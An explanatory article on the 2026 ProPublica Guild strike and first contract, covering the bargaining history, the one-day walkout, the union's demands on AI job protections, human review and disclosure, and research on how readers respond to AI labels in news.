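# The 2026 ProPublica strike and the dispute over AI job protections

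## What are ProPublica and its union, and what is a first contract?

On April 8, 2026, about 150 employees of ProPublica, an American nonprofit investigative newsroom, went on strike for 24 hours. They wanted a first union contract, and one obstacle was that management refused to accept limits on replacing jobs with artificial intelligence (AI). On July 31 they ratified a contract that requires ProPublica to maintain an AI policy and creates an AI committee, but the union's published summary lists no ban on replacing staff with AI.

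### The newsroom

ProPublica has published since 2008, giving its journalism away, often through partner outlets, and relying on donations. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), it took in $70.5 million in 2025 and spent $51.3 million. Individual donors gave a little over half of the income, about $36 million, and foundations gave $21.7 million. Earned income and interest came to $1.2 million, less than 2 percent of the total, so ProPublica has little exposure to the advertising and subscription losses that have shrunk other newsrooms. It does depend on continued support from its donors, of whom it counted more than 80,000.

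At the end of 2025, ProPublica also held $70.9 million in reserves, enough to cover more than sixteen months of spending at that year's rate. These figures are preliminary and unaudited, and the $19 million surplus is not all spare cash, because income includes money raised for a five-year expansion that began in 2024. Still, ProPublica was not in financial trouble. Salaries and benefits made up more than three-quarters of its spending, so any large saving would have to come mostly from payroll.

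The newsroom has more than 180 editorial staff in New York and in state and regional offices around the country. News reports at the time of the strike said it had won eight Pulitzer Prizes. ProPublica's *Pulitzer Prize Winners and Finalists* now lists nine, including a 2026 prize for local reporting shared with The Connecticut Mirror, although the page's introduction still gives eight.

ProPublica has also never had layoffs in its 18-year history, spokesperson Alexis Stephens told the Washington Post's Liam Scott in *ProPublica journalists go on strike partly over use of AI*. Mark Olalde, an environment reporter on the union's bargaining committee, acknowledged this to the journalism institute Poynter (2026), but called layoffs a "reality of modern journalism" and wanted rules in place before any came. The record is some evidence of how management likes to run ProPublica. But ProPublica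 grew over those years from a few dozen people to its present size, so the record is weak evidence of what management would do if donations fell or software took over part of the work.

### The union

The staff went public with their union, the ProPublica Guild, on June 21, 2023. In the NewsGuild's *ProPublica workers form a union and join the Guild*, the organizers reported 90 percent support and asked management for swift recognition. Their tone was friendly. Jessica Lussenhop, a reporter on the Midwest team, described herself as "a very happy ProPublica employee," and Paul Kiel, who had joined before the site launched, called a union "a natural step" in the organization's growth. They said they wanted a fairer and more secure workplace whatever happened in the rest of the industry. ChatGPT had been public for about seven months, and AI was not a large part of their case. The Objective's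 *Workers at nation's largest investigative newsroom, ProPublica, go on strike* reported that protections against generative AI became a crucial part of the negotiations only later.

The Guild is a "wall-to-wall" unit, meaning one union represents the editorial, business and operations departments. It had more than 130 members in 2023 and has more than 150 now. They include reporters, copy editors, software developers, video journalists, communications staff, reporting fellows and fundraisers. The unit excludes managers because federal law gives supervisors no right to bargain collectively. An AI clause written for the whole unit would protect fundraisers and copy editors as much as reporters.

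The Guild, whose officers are working journalists, is a bargaining unit of the NewsGuild of New York. That local represents nearly 6,000 people at employers that include The New York Times, Reuters and Time. It is part of the NewsGuild, the biggest news union in the country according to Hanaa' Tameez (2026), in *How the U.S.'s biggest news union is fighting an AI onslaught*. The NewsGuild is a division of the Communications Workers of America (CWA).

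The union has given two different dates for its recognition, though the difference does not affect the dispute. On the day of the strike, the NewsGuild's *Unionized staff at ProPublica walk off the job* dated it to August 2023. Less than four months later, the NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins first contract on third anniversary of its union recognition* described the vote of July 31, 2026, as coming three years to the day after recognition, which would make the date Monday, July 31, 2023. But the original announcement, the NewsGuild's *ProPublica Guild wins voluntary recognition*, placed it on a Thursday, and CWA's *Bargaining Update* (2023), in a newsletter dated August 10, 2023, placed it "last Thursday." The date was therefore almost certainly August 3, 2023, although the two sides may have settled the matter that Monday and announced it on the Thursday.

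### From recognition to a contract

A union at a private American company can gain the right to bargain in two main ways. It can win a secret-ballot election run by the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law, or the employer can recognize it voluntarily once there is evidence that most of the staff want it. That evidence is often signed cards. In the same newsletter, CWA reported that AT&T had recognized a union of 74 technicians in Alabama after a majority signed. Another nonprofit newsroom, the Center for Public Integrity, first signed an agreement with its staff's union and then had a neutral arbitrator confirm the majority. ProPublica also recognized its union voluntarily, about six weeks after the staff asked, by which time the Guild reported 97 percent support.

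Recognition requires an employer to negotiate with the union, but does not itself bring a raise or new protection against dismissal. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm that writes for employers, says the employer must bargain in good faith over virtually all the terms and conditions of employment. The firm is discussing unions that have won elections, but the duty is the same after voluntary recognition. Good faith means that both sides must meet and sincerely try to reach an agreement, though the law does not require them to reach one, accept a proposal or make a concession. ProPublica could therefore lawfully keep refusing a ban on AI replacement as long as it bargained about it in good faith, and the Guild could lawfully strike to change management's mind. During bargaining, an employer generally may not change working conditions on its own. Two days before the strike, the Guild filed a charge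 accusing ProPublica of doing so with its AI policy.

Unions took an average of 463 days to reach a first contract as of June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What the 'First Contract' Metric Reveals—and Conceals* (2026). There is no official statistic because employers and unions do not have to notify the government when they ratify a contract. Bloomberg Law's analysts instead cross-reference two of the company's own databases, as its *How Long Does It Take Unions to Reach First Contracts?* (2021) explained.

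The average also makes the process look quicker than it is because it leaves out unions that are still bargaining or have given up. In a study summarized by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank allied with organized labor, 43 percent of new unions had no first contract after two years.

ProPublica's first contract was slow by either measure. It took 1,093 days from August 3, 2023, to ratification, well over twice the average. Bargaining began only in December 2023, but the talks still lasted more than 900 days. Forbes staff, who belong to the same local, took even longer. They organized in 2021 and ratified their first contract on September 1, 2026, after two work stoppages, according to the NewsGuild's *Forbes Union wins first contract four years after unionizing* (2026).

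Part of the reason is that there is more to negotiate. In a renewal, both sides start from the old contract and argue about changes, but in a first contract they build "from the ground up," as Barnes & Thornburg put it, and must agree on wording for every subject from overtime to vacations. There is also no expiring contract to create a natural deadline. Existing pay and rules continue during the talks, which suits an employer who is content with them more than staff who want them changed.

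Unions and their allies put more of the blame on employers. The study that the Economic Policy Institute cites found that illegal conduct by employers was "associated with a significant delay," and concluded that employers actively undermine bargaining. Some surely do, but the association is hard to interpret, because an employer determined to resist a union may both break the law and bargain slowly, and because long negotiations leave more time for violations. The length of the ProPublica talks alone does not show that management was stalling.

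Congress has considered limiting how long this process can take. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *U.S. House could soon pass legislation making it easier for workers*, the Faster Labor Contracts Act would set a timetable for bargaining, then mediation, and, if that fails, binding arbitration, in which an outsider decides the terms. By mid-June 2026, the House had passed the bill and the Senate was still considering it. Under such a law, an arbitrator might have decided the AI terms of ProPublica's contract without a strike.

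### What a contract adds

ProPublica already had pay scales, benefits and, from March 2026, published principles on AI, but its staff wanted a contract. An employer writes its own policy, judges whether it has followed it, and can usually rewrite it later, whereas a contract runs for a fixed term and neither side can change it alone. In a 2023 Washington Post story that The Spokesman-Review also ran, Kiel said that management had talked to reporters about their concerns, but that a contract could set out clear expectations. In 2026, Olalde told Scott that the union agreed with the principles in ProPublica's AI policy and wanted them in the contract.

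Contracts also protect management. In *In the Matter of the Arbitration*, the arbitrator Sarah Miller Espinosa (2026) quotes the current contract at The Washington Post. That contract lets the company make every decision about running the business, including how many people to employ, "except as limited by a specific provision." A union that works under such language and wants to restrict layoffs, for AI or any other reason, has to win a provision that does so, because general statements about valuing human journalists would not be enough.

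Four kinds of contract provision recur in the ProPublica dispute. The most basic is **just cause**, a rule that the employer may discipline or fire someone only for a sufficient, provable reason and by a fair process. Most private-sector employees in the United States instead work "at will," meaning their employer can fire them for any reason the law does not forbid. Under just cause, a reporter who files one story late could expect a warning rather than dismissal.

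A rule like this is enforced through **grievance and arbitration**. The union files a grievance, a formal complaint that the employer has broken the contract. If the two sides cannot settle it, a neutral arbitrator hears evidence and rules. Karen Attiah's case at The Washington Post recently involved both provisions. The Post fired Attiah, an opinion columnist, in September 2025 over social media posts about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. WTOP (2026), a Washington radio station, reported that Attiah and the union filed a grievance. The parties agreed that the arbitrator, Espinosa, would decide whether the Post had "good and sufficient cause," that contract's version of just cause, and if not, what the remedy should be. In June 2026 Espinosa heard three witnesses for the company and two for the union, including Attiah.

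The union argued that the contract allowed a firing only after progressive discipline (a series of escalating penalties) or for "gross misconduct," according to Axios' *Arbitrator says Washington Post writer wrongfully fired over Charlie Kirk posts* (2026). Espinosa rejected the company's claim of gross misconduct and ordered it to reinstate Attiah with full back pay, according to Fortune's *Jeff Bezos ordered to reinstate fired Black opinion writer at Washington Post* (2026). The process took about eleven months. Under the Post contract, most employees cannot grieve a dismissal in their first six months.

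ProPublica's employees had no such procedure before July 2026. A contract takes effect only when the members ratify it, according to Museums Moving Forward, a group that studies museum workplaces. Until then, the Guild could complain to the labor board if it thought ProPublica had broken federal law, but it had no contract to enforce through an arbitrator.

Just cause ordinarily covers dismissals for something the employee did, not job cuts made because money is short or a machine can do the work, so unions negotiate separately over layoffs. **Seniority in layoffs** gives longer-serving employees more protection when an employer cuts jobs. If ProPublica cut one of three equivalent copy-editing jobs under a strict seniority rule, the most recently hired editor would leave. Such a rule doesn't limit how many jobs management can cut, but it does prevent management from using a layoff to get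 rid of its most expensive or troublesome veterans.

A **recall list** gives laid-off employees priority for new openings for a set period. Under the one-year recall period in the Forbes contract, a photo editor laid off in January 2027 would have priority until January 2028. ProPublica's contract has a 14-month list. Its value depends on whether the employer is hiring. Jobs cut after a bad year for donations may come back within those 14 months, but if an AI system has taken over the work, there may be no similar opening.

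## How did the talks lead to a strike on April 8, 2026?

### From bargaining to a practice picket

Bargaining began in December 2023. Twenty-eight months later, the two sides still had no agreement on discipline, layoffs, pay or AI. The first three come up in almost every first contract, but AI became a serious issue only during the talks. The Objective attributed this partly to ProPublica's own involvement with the technology. In 2025 ProPublica joined a fellowship program at the Lenfest Institute, a journalism nonprofit, to explore whether an AI system could sort and route incoming news tips.

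In the same year, the Guild joined 16 other unions at nonprofit newsrooms in a campaign for "news not slop." The unions wanted common rules on AI, including a ban on layoffs caused by it. Olalde told Poynter that the Guild then made "concession after concession" on AI, but that management still would not give staff a say in how, why and when ProPublica used it. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer, gave management's reason in *Fighting the Machine* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article. He thought it was too soon to make guarantees about AI in a contract that would last several years.

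Early in 2026 the Guild began publicly preparing for a strike. More than 80 percent of its members signed a pledge to walk out unless they got a fair contract, according to *Ready to Strike*, a post by the NYC CLC, New York City's federation of unions. Such a pledge isn't binding, but it lets organizers count their support before risking a formal vote.

On Wednesday, February 11, the Guild held a practice picket. About 140 employees stopped work for an hour that afternoon, according to *ProPublica Workers Demand Accountability*, from the New York news site Hell Gate. The union also picketed ProPublica's offices in Washington, Chicago and Austin that month. Jon Schleuss, the president of the national NewsGuild, wrote in NewsGuild-CWA's *Newsletter* that he joined about half a dozen workers in downtown Washington.

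### The vote, the charge and the letter

By the union's account, ProPublica put its AI policy into effect on March 13 without bargaining over it. The strike vote closed about a week later. According to NewsGuild of New York's *Unionized staff at ProPublica vote to strike* (2026), 99 percent of the unit took part, and 92 percent of them voted yes. In a unit of about 150, that is roughly 137 votes for a strike and 12 against. That release and TheWrap's *ProPublica's Unionized Staff Vote to Authorize Strike* both reported that voting ended on a Thursday evening. The date was probably March 19, since thehuman2ai's *ProPublica newsroom strike over AI* (2026), a summary of a report by the journalism site Nieman Lab, dated the vote to Friday, March 20.

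The vote gave the Guild's bargaining committee the power to call a strike, and the committee waited almost three weeks before using it. CJR reported that the union had authorized five days of striking. The April 8 walkout used one, leaving four if the talks remained stalled.

Rationing strike days also limited the cost to members, who expected to lose their pay for any time on strike. They set up a fund for colleagues who couldn't afford to miss a day. The fundraising page, ProPublica Guild's *Support ProPublica Workers in Our Fight for a Fair Contract*, lists $31,692 from 464 donors, or about $211 for each member of the unit. That would help the lowest-paid staff through a short strike but would not have sustained the whole unit through a long one. Members said they ran the fund themselves because the NewsGuild may not raise money outside its dues.

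The union filed its charge over the AI policy with the National Labor Relations Board on Monday, April 6, according to the docket, NLRB's *Pro Publica* (2026). In its strike announcement, ProPublica Guild's *ProPublica is on strike*, the union wrote that it had filed "yesterday," which would be April 7.

The charge also affected the legal status of the strike. *The Journalists Striking Over AI* (Muldowney, 2026) includes a photograph of picketers holding signs that read "On ULP Strike"; ULP stands for unfair labor practice. American law allows an employer to permanently replace workers who strike over pay or conditions, but not those who strike over an unfair labor practice, who are entitled to their jobs back when they offer to return. This protection applies only if the employer broke the law and the violation helped cause the strike, so filing a charge isn't enough to secure it. ProPublica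 was unlikely to permanently replace 150 people during a 24-hour walkout, so the label would have mattered more in a longer strike.

On Tuesday, April 7, Schleuss wrote to ProPublica's management, urging it to accept contract language on AI. Tucker (2026) quoted part of the letter in *Support ProPublica Guild, ready to strike for AI safeguards*. Schleuss pointed to two ProPublica investigations that had used AI. In one, reporters used it to find nonprofits that had removed language about diversity from their statements. In the other, on cuts to federal health agencies, they used it to group job types and then checked the results by hand. These examples helped the union by making it harder to portray the Guild as opposed to AI. They also gave some support to management's argument that AI could help investigative reporters, but they didn't address whether ProPublica should promise not to replace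 anyone.

Unions at other news organizations were also raising complaints about AI that week. On Monday the union at The Associated Press alleged that the company had ignored a request to bargain over AI, and on Tuesday union leaders at The New York Times called the newspaper's AI standards "woefully inadequate," according to Poynter. When ProPublica's staff walked out on Wednesday, media reporters could already cover the strike as part of a broader story about AI and newsroom labor.

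### The day of the strike

The New York picket ran from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., with a rally at 12:30. Staff from every department marched around Scabby the Rat, the inflatable that American unions bring to labor disputes. Hell Gate's *ProPublica's One-Day Strike Against AI* reported that they chanted "Bad contracts make poor journalism!" and told management that it could not replace them with AI. About two dozen people picketed in New York, according to a Nieman Lab report quoted in Slashdot's *First US Newsroom Strike For AI Protections Staged by ProPublica's Journalists*. Scott counted about a dozen more in Washington, a few blocks from the White House. Jeremy Kohler, a reporter based in St. Louis, traveled to Chicago to join the picket there.

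Far fewer people picketed than went on strike. News reports put the number of strikers at about 150, but that is the size of the whole unit, so it may be slightly high.

The Guild also asked readers to observe a "digital picket line" for the day by staying off ProPublica's website and social media and not opening its stories on other platforms. Some supporters joined in. Tucker, who edits the Washington State labor news site The STAND, left ProPublica's articles out of that day's roundup, *WA unions* (2026). Union members also skipped a virtual panel ProPublica was hosting that day on how to use its database of political appointees' financial disclosures.

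ProPublica relies on donations, so a reader boycott would hurt it less than a newspaper that sells advertising. Losing a day's traffic cost it very little money. The strike was more of a threat to its reputation, especially among the donors and foundations that fund it. Supporters launched a petition on the day of the strike that had about 4,200 signatures by the next morning, but there is no way to tell how many signers were donors.

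At the New York rally, union leaders were harsher about management than many of the staff were. CWA District 1's *STRIKE ALERT! NewsGuild-CWA Members Walk Off the Job at ProPublica* reported accusations of "union-busting," and an official, Billy Gallagher, complained of "two years of stalls." The union-busting accusation is hard to reconcile with ProPublica's voluntary recognition of the union. Olalde, who had helped organize a Gannett newspaper in California before joining ProPublica, made a narrower complaint. Olalde told Poynter that ProPublica was not fighting the union over wages and benefits as Gannett, now called USA Today Co., had. But some of its positions on AI and job protection closely resembled those of the for-profit chain, and Olalde had expected better of a nonprofit.

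### How much of the strike was about AI?

The union had three main demands besides AI: just cause, seniority in layoffs, and raises that kept up with the cost of living.

The union was also trying to narrow pay gaps within ProPublica. ProPublica often requires its business-side employees to live in New York City, where the cost of living is high, but they tend to earn less than its journalists. Local reporters tend to earn less than national ones. Kohler, on the Chicago picket line, spoke of "significant gaps in pay" between teams and regions. A ProPublica spokesperson answered that the organization's salaries and benefits "already exceed those of many other news organizations." Both may well be right, since a newsroom can pay well by industry standards and still pay a fundraiser too little to live comfortably in Manhattan.

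The two sides gave conflicting accounts of just cause. Schleuss wrote that management had refused to agree to it. Management told Poynter that its proposals on just cause and other issues mirrored the contracts at The Atlantic and The New Yorker, and TheWrap's *ProPublica Union Launches 24-Hour Walkout After AI Talks Stymie Contract Negotiations* reported that management also compared them to the contract at The New York Times. Perhaps ProPublica had offered a form of just cause that the union thought too weak. If so, by April they were arguing over the wording of the rule rather than whether to have one.

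Reporters disagreed about how much weight to give AI. Scott put it "at the heart of the dispute." In February, Bauder (2026) had called it the "chief sticking point" in an Associated Press story, *More complex by the day*. The New York Times was more cautious, writing in a headline reproduced by The STAND that the journalists were striking "Partly Over A.I."

The union's statements did not list its grievances in a consistent order. In its March announcement of the vote, the NewsGuild of New York listed job security first and AI second. Its *ON STRIKE*, published on the day of the strike, gave almost the same list but put AI first. The Guild's own announcement that day kept AI second, while CWA's regional office and the members who wrote the fundraising page put it last. The order of a list in a press release is weak evidence of priorities, but the change between March and April suggests that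 the New York local had noticed that AI interested the press.

The union's actions are better evidence of its priorities than the order of its lists. It filed its charge over AI, and Schleuss devoted the letter on the eve of the strike to AI as well. The charge is imperfect evidence, though, because it reflected opportunity as well as importance. ProPublica had introduced an AI policy during bargaining, which gave the union something specific to challenge. A refusal to offer bigger raises would not have given it the same grounds for a charge.

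The demand for seniority rules was also tied to AI. ProPublica had never had layoffs, but Olalde did not believe that would last, "especially with the industry doing its latest pivot to artificial intelligence." For a member with that view, seniority rules were partly a defense against AI.

Few of the strikers quoted in the press said that ProPublica was about to automate their jobs. Kirsten Berg, a reporter on the Washington picket line, expressed faith to Scott that the outlet wasn't trying to replace reporters with AI. Agnel Philip, the Guild's unit chair, told CJR that ProPublica had so far been conservative with the technology and that staff wanted "a seat at that table." The strikers' dispute was over who would make later decisions about AI and whether staff should have to rely on management's goodwill.

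AI was a major cause of the strike and the reason it became national news. But after more than two years without a contract, the disputes over discipline, layoffs and pay could probably have led to a strike on their own. It is less clear that 92 percent of voters would have backed a strike over AI alone.

### Was it the first newsroom strike over AI?

People were calling the strike a first before it happened. Bauder's story said a ProPublica strike was believed to be the first in the news business with AI as the chief sticking point. After the March vote, Nieman Lab ran a report by Andrew Deck with a headline, also in its *The Weekly Wrap* (2026), about "the first U.S. newsroom strike over AI protections." According to thehuman2ai, the report itself claimed only that this was the first time a "major" American newsroom had authorized a strike "at least partly" over AI protections. Nieman Lab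 kept both qualifications in April, when it wrote, as quoted by Slashdot, that a major newsroom had for the first time gone on strike "partly" to demand protection from AI-related layoffs. CJR used similar qualifications.

The claim needs "partly" because the Guild had several other demands, and "major" because staff at some small newspaper may already have walked out with an AI proposal on their list, which national reporters could easily have missed. With both qualifiers the claim is plausible, and none of these accounts names an earlier case. Bauder's version is harder to defend because it depends on AI having been the chief issue.

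The Objective called the ProPublica strike the first work stoppage in the United States "called in part over guardrails around generative AI." That is wrong. The strike can be a first only among newsrooms, because two Hollywood unions struck in 2023 for limits on generative AI and better pay. The Writers Guild of America, which represents film and television writers, struck for 148 days, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for 118. Both strikes were far longer than ProPublica's and involved many thousands of people.

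Muldowney called ProPublica's staff "the first journalists to take strike action over AI provisions," without limiting the claim to one country. It is doubtful that they were the first in the world. Italy's main journalists' union called two strike days over publishers' refusal to accept basic rules on AI, according to Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, which also describes the ProPublica dispute.

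About 140 ProPublica staff had already stopped work for an hour in February, partly over AI. Nobody seems to have counted that as a strike, and The New York Times called the April 8 walkout the first "major" labor action at the organization.

Susan DeCarava, the president of the New York local, predicted on the picket line that there would be more conflicts over who has a say in how newsrooms use AI. In November 2026, Reuters journalists, who belong to the same local, authorized a strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages. It would be their first open-ended stoppage since 1980 if the bargaining committee called it (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*).

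## What did the union want the contract to say about AI, and why did management refuse?

ProPublica's managers and staff disagreed about whether to put promises about AI in the contract, but they agreed about much of what AI should do in the newsroom. Neither side wanted it to write stories, at least for now, and reporters had already used it to sort through large sets of records. In *Unionized ProPublica staff are on strike over AI, layoffs, and wages*, Sato (2026) reported that staff opinions varied and that some members hoped AI would take over tedious tasks.

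Management's general reason for refusing almost all of the union's AI proposals was that AI was changing too fast for guarantees in a multiyear contract. Evans told Bauder that it would be "a mistake to freeze editorial decisions" in that way. ProPublica's spokespeople said they would rather explore how AI could make more room for investigative reporting than make promises they could not responsibly keep.

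Some union negotiators agreed that AI was hard to bargain over because it kept changing. Tony Winton of the News Media Guild, which represents staff at The Associated Press and the Guardian's American newsroom, told the Reuters Institute that AI was "a moving target" and compared bargaining over it to nailing Jell-O to a wall. Winton still wanted contract language on AI, and the guild had already won some.

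### Layoffs and replacement

The ProPublica Guild's central demand was a promise that its members would not lose their jobs to AI. Olalde told Scott that the union had asked ProPublica to commit to not replacing jobs with AI. The Nieman Lab report that Slashdot quoted described a proposal to prohibit layoffs resulting from AI. These promises differ because management could replace a job without laying anyone off, for example by giving a retired copy editor's work to software instead of hiring a successor.

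A contract at Ziff Davis, a digital media company, contains the narrower promise. According to CWA (2026), the company may not lay off union-represented employees because it introduces generative AI, or use the technology to lower their base salaries. The clause's definition of generative AI excludes existing aids such as spell-check. The clause would protect the copy editor from such a layoff, but it would not require the company to hire a replacement after the editor retired.

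Instead of a ban, ProPublica offered larger severance to anyone it laid off because of AI, which Evans called an "unlikely event." Management had made the offer by February 27, when the Lethbridge Herald (2026) ran Bauder's story, and Nieman Lab still described it as the counterproposal in April. Other unions have accepted this kind of clause. The PEN Guild, which represents journalists at Politico and E&E News, has a contract that requires higher severance for AI-related layoffs.

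Management's offer of extra severance for AI layoffs weakened two possible objections to banning them. ProPublica would have to decide which layoffs AI had caused, so it could hardly argue that nobody could identify them. It also could hardly object to making promises about AI in a multiyear contract, since the severance clause would be one. Management also promised the union that it would not use AI to create digital replicas, which CJR described as replicas of employees' work. A similar offer at The New York Times covered reporters' images, voices and likenesses. Management was therefore willing to make some commitments about AI, but not to give up the option of cutting jobs.

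The NewsGuild of New York said management had "rejected any restrictions on replacing jobs with AI." The severance offer is consistent with that statement, because severance makes a layoff more expensive but doesn't restrict it.

Union leaders sometimes defended the demand by saying that AI could never do the work. In the NewsGuild's December 2025 release, *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop*, Olalde said no AI function, "no matter how advanced," could replace a human's ability to weigh the ethics of a story or relate to its subjects. Schleuss told Bauder that people were better at finding stories and interviewing sources "than AI ever will be." These forecasts are risky, and they do little to support a job guarantee, because staff would have less need of protection from software that could never replace them.

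A better argument, which doesn't depend on what AI will be able to do, is that an employer short of money may replace people with software that does the job somewhat worse. And many of the Guild's members are not investigative reporters. J. David McSwane, who covers civil rights, pointed out to Scott that AI can't knock on someone's door, but a copy editor or a fundraiser writing grant reports spends much of the day on work that doesn't require that.

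### A say over new tools, and a right to refuse them

The Guild also wanted a say in how, why and when ProPublica introduced AI. Through the "news not slop" campaign, it had asked for the right to keep bargaining over generative AI after signing a contract. According to The Objective, the campaign also called for a ban on monitoring employees' use of AI tools, and for publishers to get the union's consent and pay compensation before selling employees' work to train AI. Those last two demands got much less attention at ProPublica.

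By the union's account, management ruled out bargaining over AI issues as they came up, Muldowney reported, citing an interview Olalde gave to Nieman. Evans's warning about freezing editorial decisions doesn't explain this refusal well, since an agreement to negotiate later freezes very few decisions. Management may have had the more practical worry that editors, who often try new software, might stop doing so if they had to negotiate over every transcription tool or search feature.

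The union's most unusual demand was a right to refuse AI tools. Olalde told Poynter that members should be able to decline a tool without being disciplined if they believed in good faith that it would introduce errors, slow down their work or violate ProPublica's ethical guidelines. A good-faith belief is one held honestly, even if it turns out to be mistaken. For example, a reporter could refuse an editor's instruction to summarize a thousand pages of court records with a tool that the reporter had caught inventing quotations.

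Management ruled this out too, according to Muldowney. In public, it gave only its general argument about uncertainty. Under ProPublica's policy, as quoted by TheWrap, "Our journalists are responsible for everything we publish." If reporters must answer for errors, it seems fair to let them reject a tool that they think will cause some, or one that breaks ProPublica's own rules.

The part about slowing down work is harder to defend. Almost any new tool slows people down at first, so an employee who disliked AI could nearly always find an honest reason to refuse it. The proposal would also have reversed the usual practice under union contracts, which is to follow a disputed order and file a grievance afterward unless the order is dangerous. Management would have given up a good deal of everyday authority. A right to refuse AI only on grounds of accuracy or ethics would have been easier to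 accept.

Berg, who was on the Washington picket line, told Scott that the disagreement was about trust. Berg said management wanted the staff to trust it and the editors, while the staff wanted management to trust "that we know what's best for our journalism."

### Human involvement

The union wanted the contract to require human involvement whenever ProPublica used AI. Schleuss told Bauder that keeping a journalist involved would prevent errors and help an outlet earn its readers' trust. ProPublica had already promised in its policy that staff would review any work done with AI, so the dispute was about whether to make that practice enforceable.

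The New York Times had a similar dispute. The newspaper's editorial principles already forbid journalists to use generative AI without human guidance and review. But CJR reported that Times managers were reluctant to put that rule in a contract because they thought they needed flexibility as the technology evolved.

Managers have some reason to worry about the wording. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at Poynter, supports requirements for human involvement but told Bauder that people can interpret them in different ways. If a news outlet runs a chatbot that answers readers' questions, nobody edits each answer before the reader sees it. A strict clause might forbid the chatbot, while a loose one might count an occasional check as human review.

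A loose clause might also fail to protect the work that journalists care about. At The Plain Dealer in Cleveland, some reporters interview people and collect information, AI drafts the article, and a human edits it. People are still involved, but the reporter no longer writes the story. Campbell told Sato that some staff at ProPublica were struggling with the idea of AI taking over "core functions that can be done better by humans." To prevent that, a clause would have to list the functions people must perform, and that list would be more likely to go out of date than a loose clause.

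The union replied that an employer can ignore or change its own policy. In an example from Bauder's story, the technology site Ars Technica published quotations that AI had fabricated and failed to follow its own policy of telling readers when it used AI. A contract would not have prevented the mistake, but it could have given employees a way to challenge the breach of policy.

A negotiation at the Rochester Democrat and Chronicle, a Gannett newspaper, illustrates the second. Digiday reported that the company's revised proposal to the union dropped a statement that AI was not a replacement for local reporting. The new draft allowed Gannett to generate news content with AI and modify its ethical guidelines on AI "from time to time." A union gains little from a contract clause that merely refers to a policy management can rewrite.

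No one has reported that ProPublica gave its staff a comparable draft, and its published principles were stricter. Still, Olalde described them to Sato as "a little bit squishy" and told Poynter that they did not cover job protections or give workers any input. So copying them into the contract would have met only some of the union's demands.

### Do readers want to know?

The Guild also wanted ProPublica to tell the public when it used AI to produce a story, which ProPublica had already promised to do in its own policy. Unlike the other demands, this one has a drawback with readers, who say they want disclosure but tend to trust a news outlet less when it discloses AI use.

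Benjamin Toff, who directs the Minnesota Journalism Center at the University of Minnesota, has done much of the research on this. Toff and Simon recruited 1,483 Americans online for *Or they could just not use it?* and gave each of them one of three articles generated by a startup's software. The articles covered the film "Barbie," a summit of the BRICS countries, and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, son of then-President Joe Biden. They attributed all three articles to an invented news organization. They randomly chose which readers saw a label disclosing the use of AI, and which saw a list of the original reports the article was based on.

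On a scale from 0 to 10, readers who saw no AI label rated the organization's trustworthiness at 5.9 on average, and those who saw the label rated it at 5.5. The difference is small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The two groups still rated the articles about equally for accuracy and fairness.

More than 80 percent of each group nevertheless said that news organizations should tell people when they use AI. Most of those who wanted disclosure also wanted the organization to explain how it had used AI.

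Toff and Simon found the biggest drop in trust among readers who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work, which probably describes many of ProPublica's readers and donors. But the AI label made little difference when the article listed its sources, which an investigative newsroom could usually do.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to ProPublica because software had written the articles and the readers had never heard of the outlet. The participants were also younger, more educated and more liberal than the country as a whole. Later work came closer to ordinary journalism. For *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, Toff and Trusting News, an organization that helps newsrooms build trust, worked with ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland that labeled real stories and invited readers to answer a survey. Forty-two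 percent said the label made them less likely to trust the story, and 30 percent said more likely. The other 28 percent said neither, according to WYSO (2026), an Ohio public radio station.

The readers in that survey chose to respond, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably overrepresented. Bauder's story reports that 30 percent of people in one of Toff's studies did not want journalists to use AI at all, but that figure comes from the same self-selected readers. The Poynter/University of Minnesota *2025 Survey on Americans’ Attitudes about Journalism and AI* (2025) gives a better estimate for the public because it questioned 1,128 adults from a nationally representative panel. Only 20 percent of them thought news organizations should avoid AI entirely, according to the Minnesota Journalism Center's *Americans remain skeptical of AI in their news diet, MJC/Poynter study finds*.

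Trusting News and Toff also ran two more controlled experiments. In the first, with 3,995 participants, labels saying that journalists had used AI to transcribe interviews or analyze documents caused a small but statistically significant drop in trust in the organization. Trust also fell when the label said AI had written a first draft, but that drop was not statistically significant. The result for document analysis is the most relevant to ProPublica, whose reporters had used AI in roughly that way when investigating nonprofits' diversity statements.

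The second experiment, with 2,008 participants, used stories from two real outlets, USA Today and Swiss Info, and linked to their AI policies. Labels on AI-assisted translations made almost no difference to trust, and the drop for AI-written summaries was not statistically significant. The researchers changed the tasks, the outlets and the labels all at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Readers may give more credit to an outlet they know, or find a linked policy reassuring.

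It is also unclear how much a label should say. In the first experiment, participants had more confidence in the organization when the label explained how and why it had used AI and said that a human had reviewed the work. But they had the most confidence when there was no label or the label said the organization had not used AI. Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* that little was known about how the level of detail affects trust in news, and their experiment had only 40 participants.

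These findings give the union some support. In Local Media Association's *2025 News Consumer Insights* (2025), 97.8 percent of the news consumers surveyed said they would want to know if a newsroom had used AI. But an outlet that tells them may lose some of their trust, so it has a reason to disclose less or make the disclosure hard to find. In the second Trusting News experiment, more than 80 percent of participants noticed a label in the sidebar or at the bottom of the page, but only 44 percent noticed one that appeared when they moved the cursor over it. A contract could stop an employer from quietly abandoning a promise to tell readers when it uses AI.

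The research also suggests leaving the exact wording and placement of labels to editors, who can change them as they learn what works. Requiring a label for everything would be a mistake. Mahadevan told Bauder that journalists now use AI at so many stages of their work that a blanket rule could do readers a disservice. A sensible clause might require disclosure only when AI produced or substantially shaped what readers see. New York might eventually settle the question by law. In February 2026, two state legislators introduced a bill to require clear disclaimers on published material made with AI.

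### Could a contract have allowed for change?

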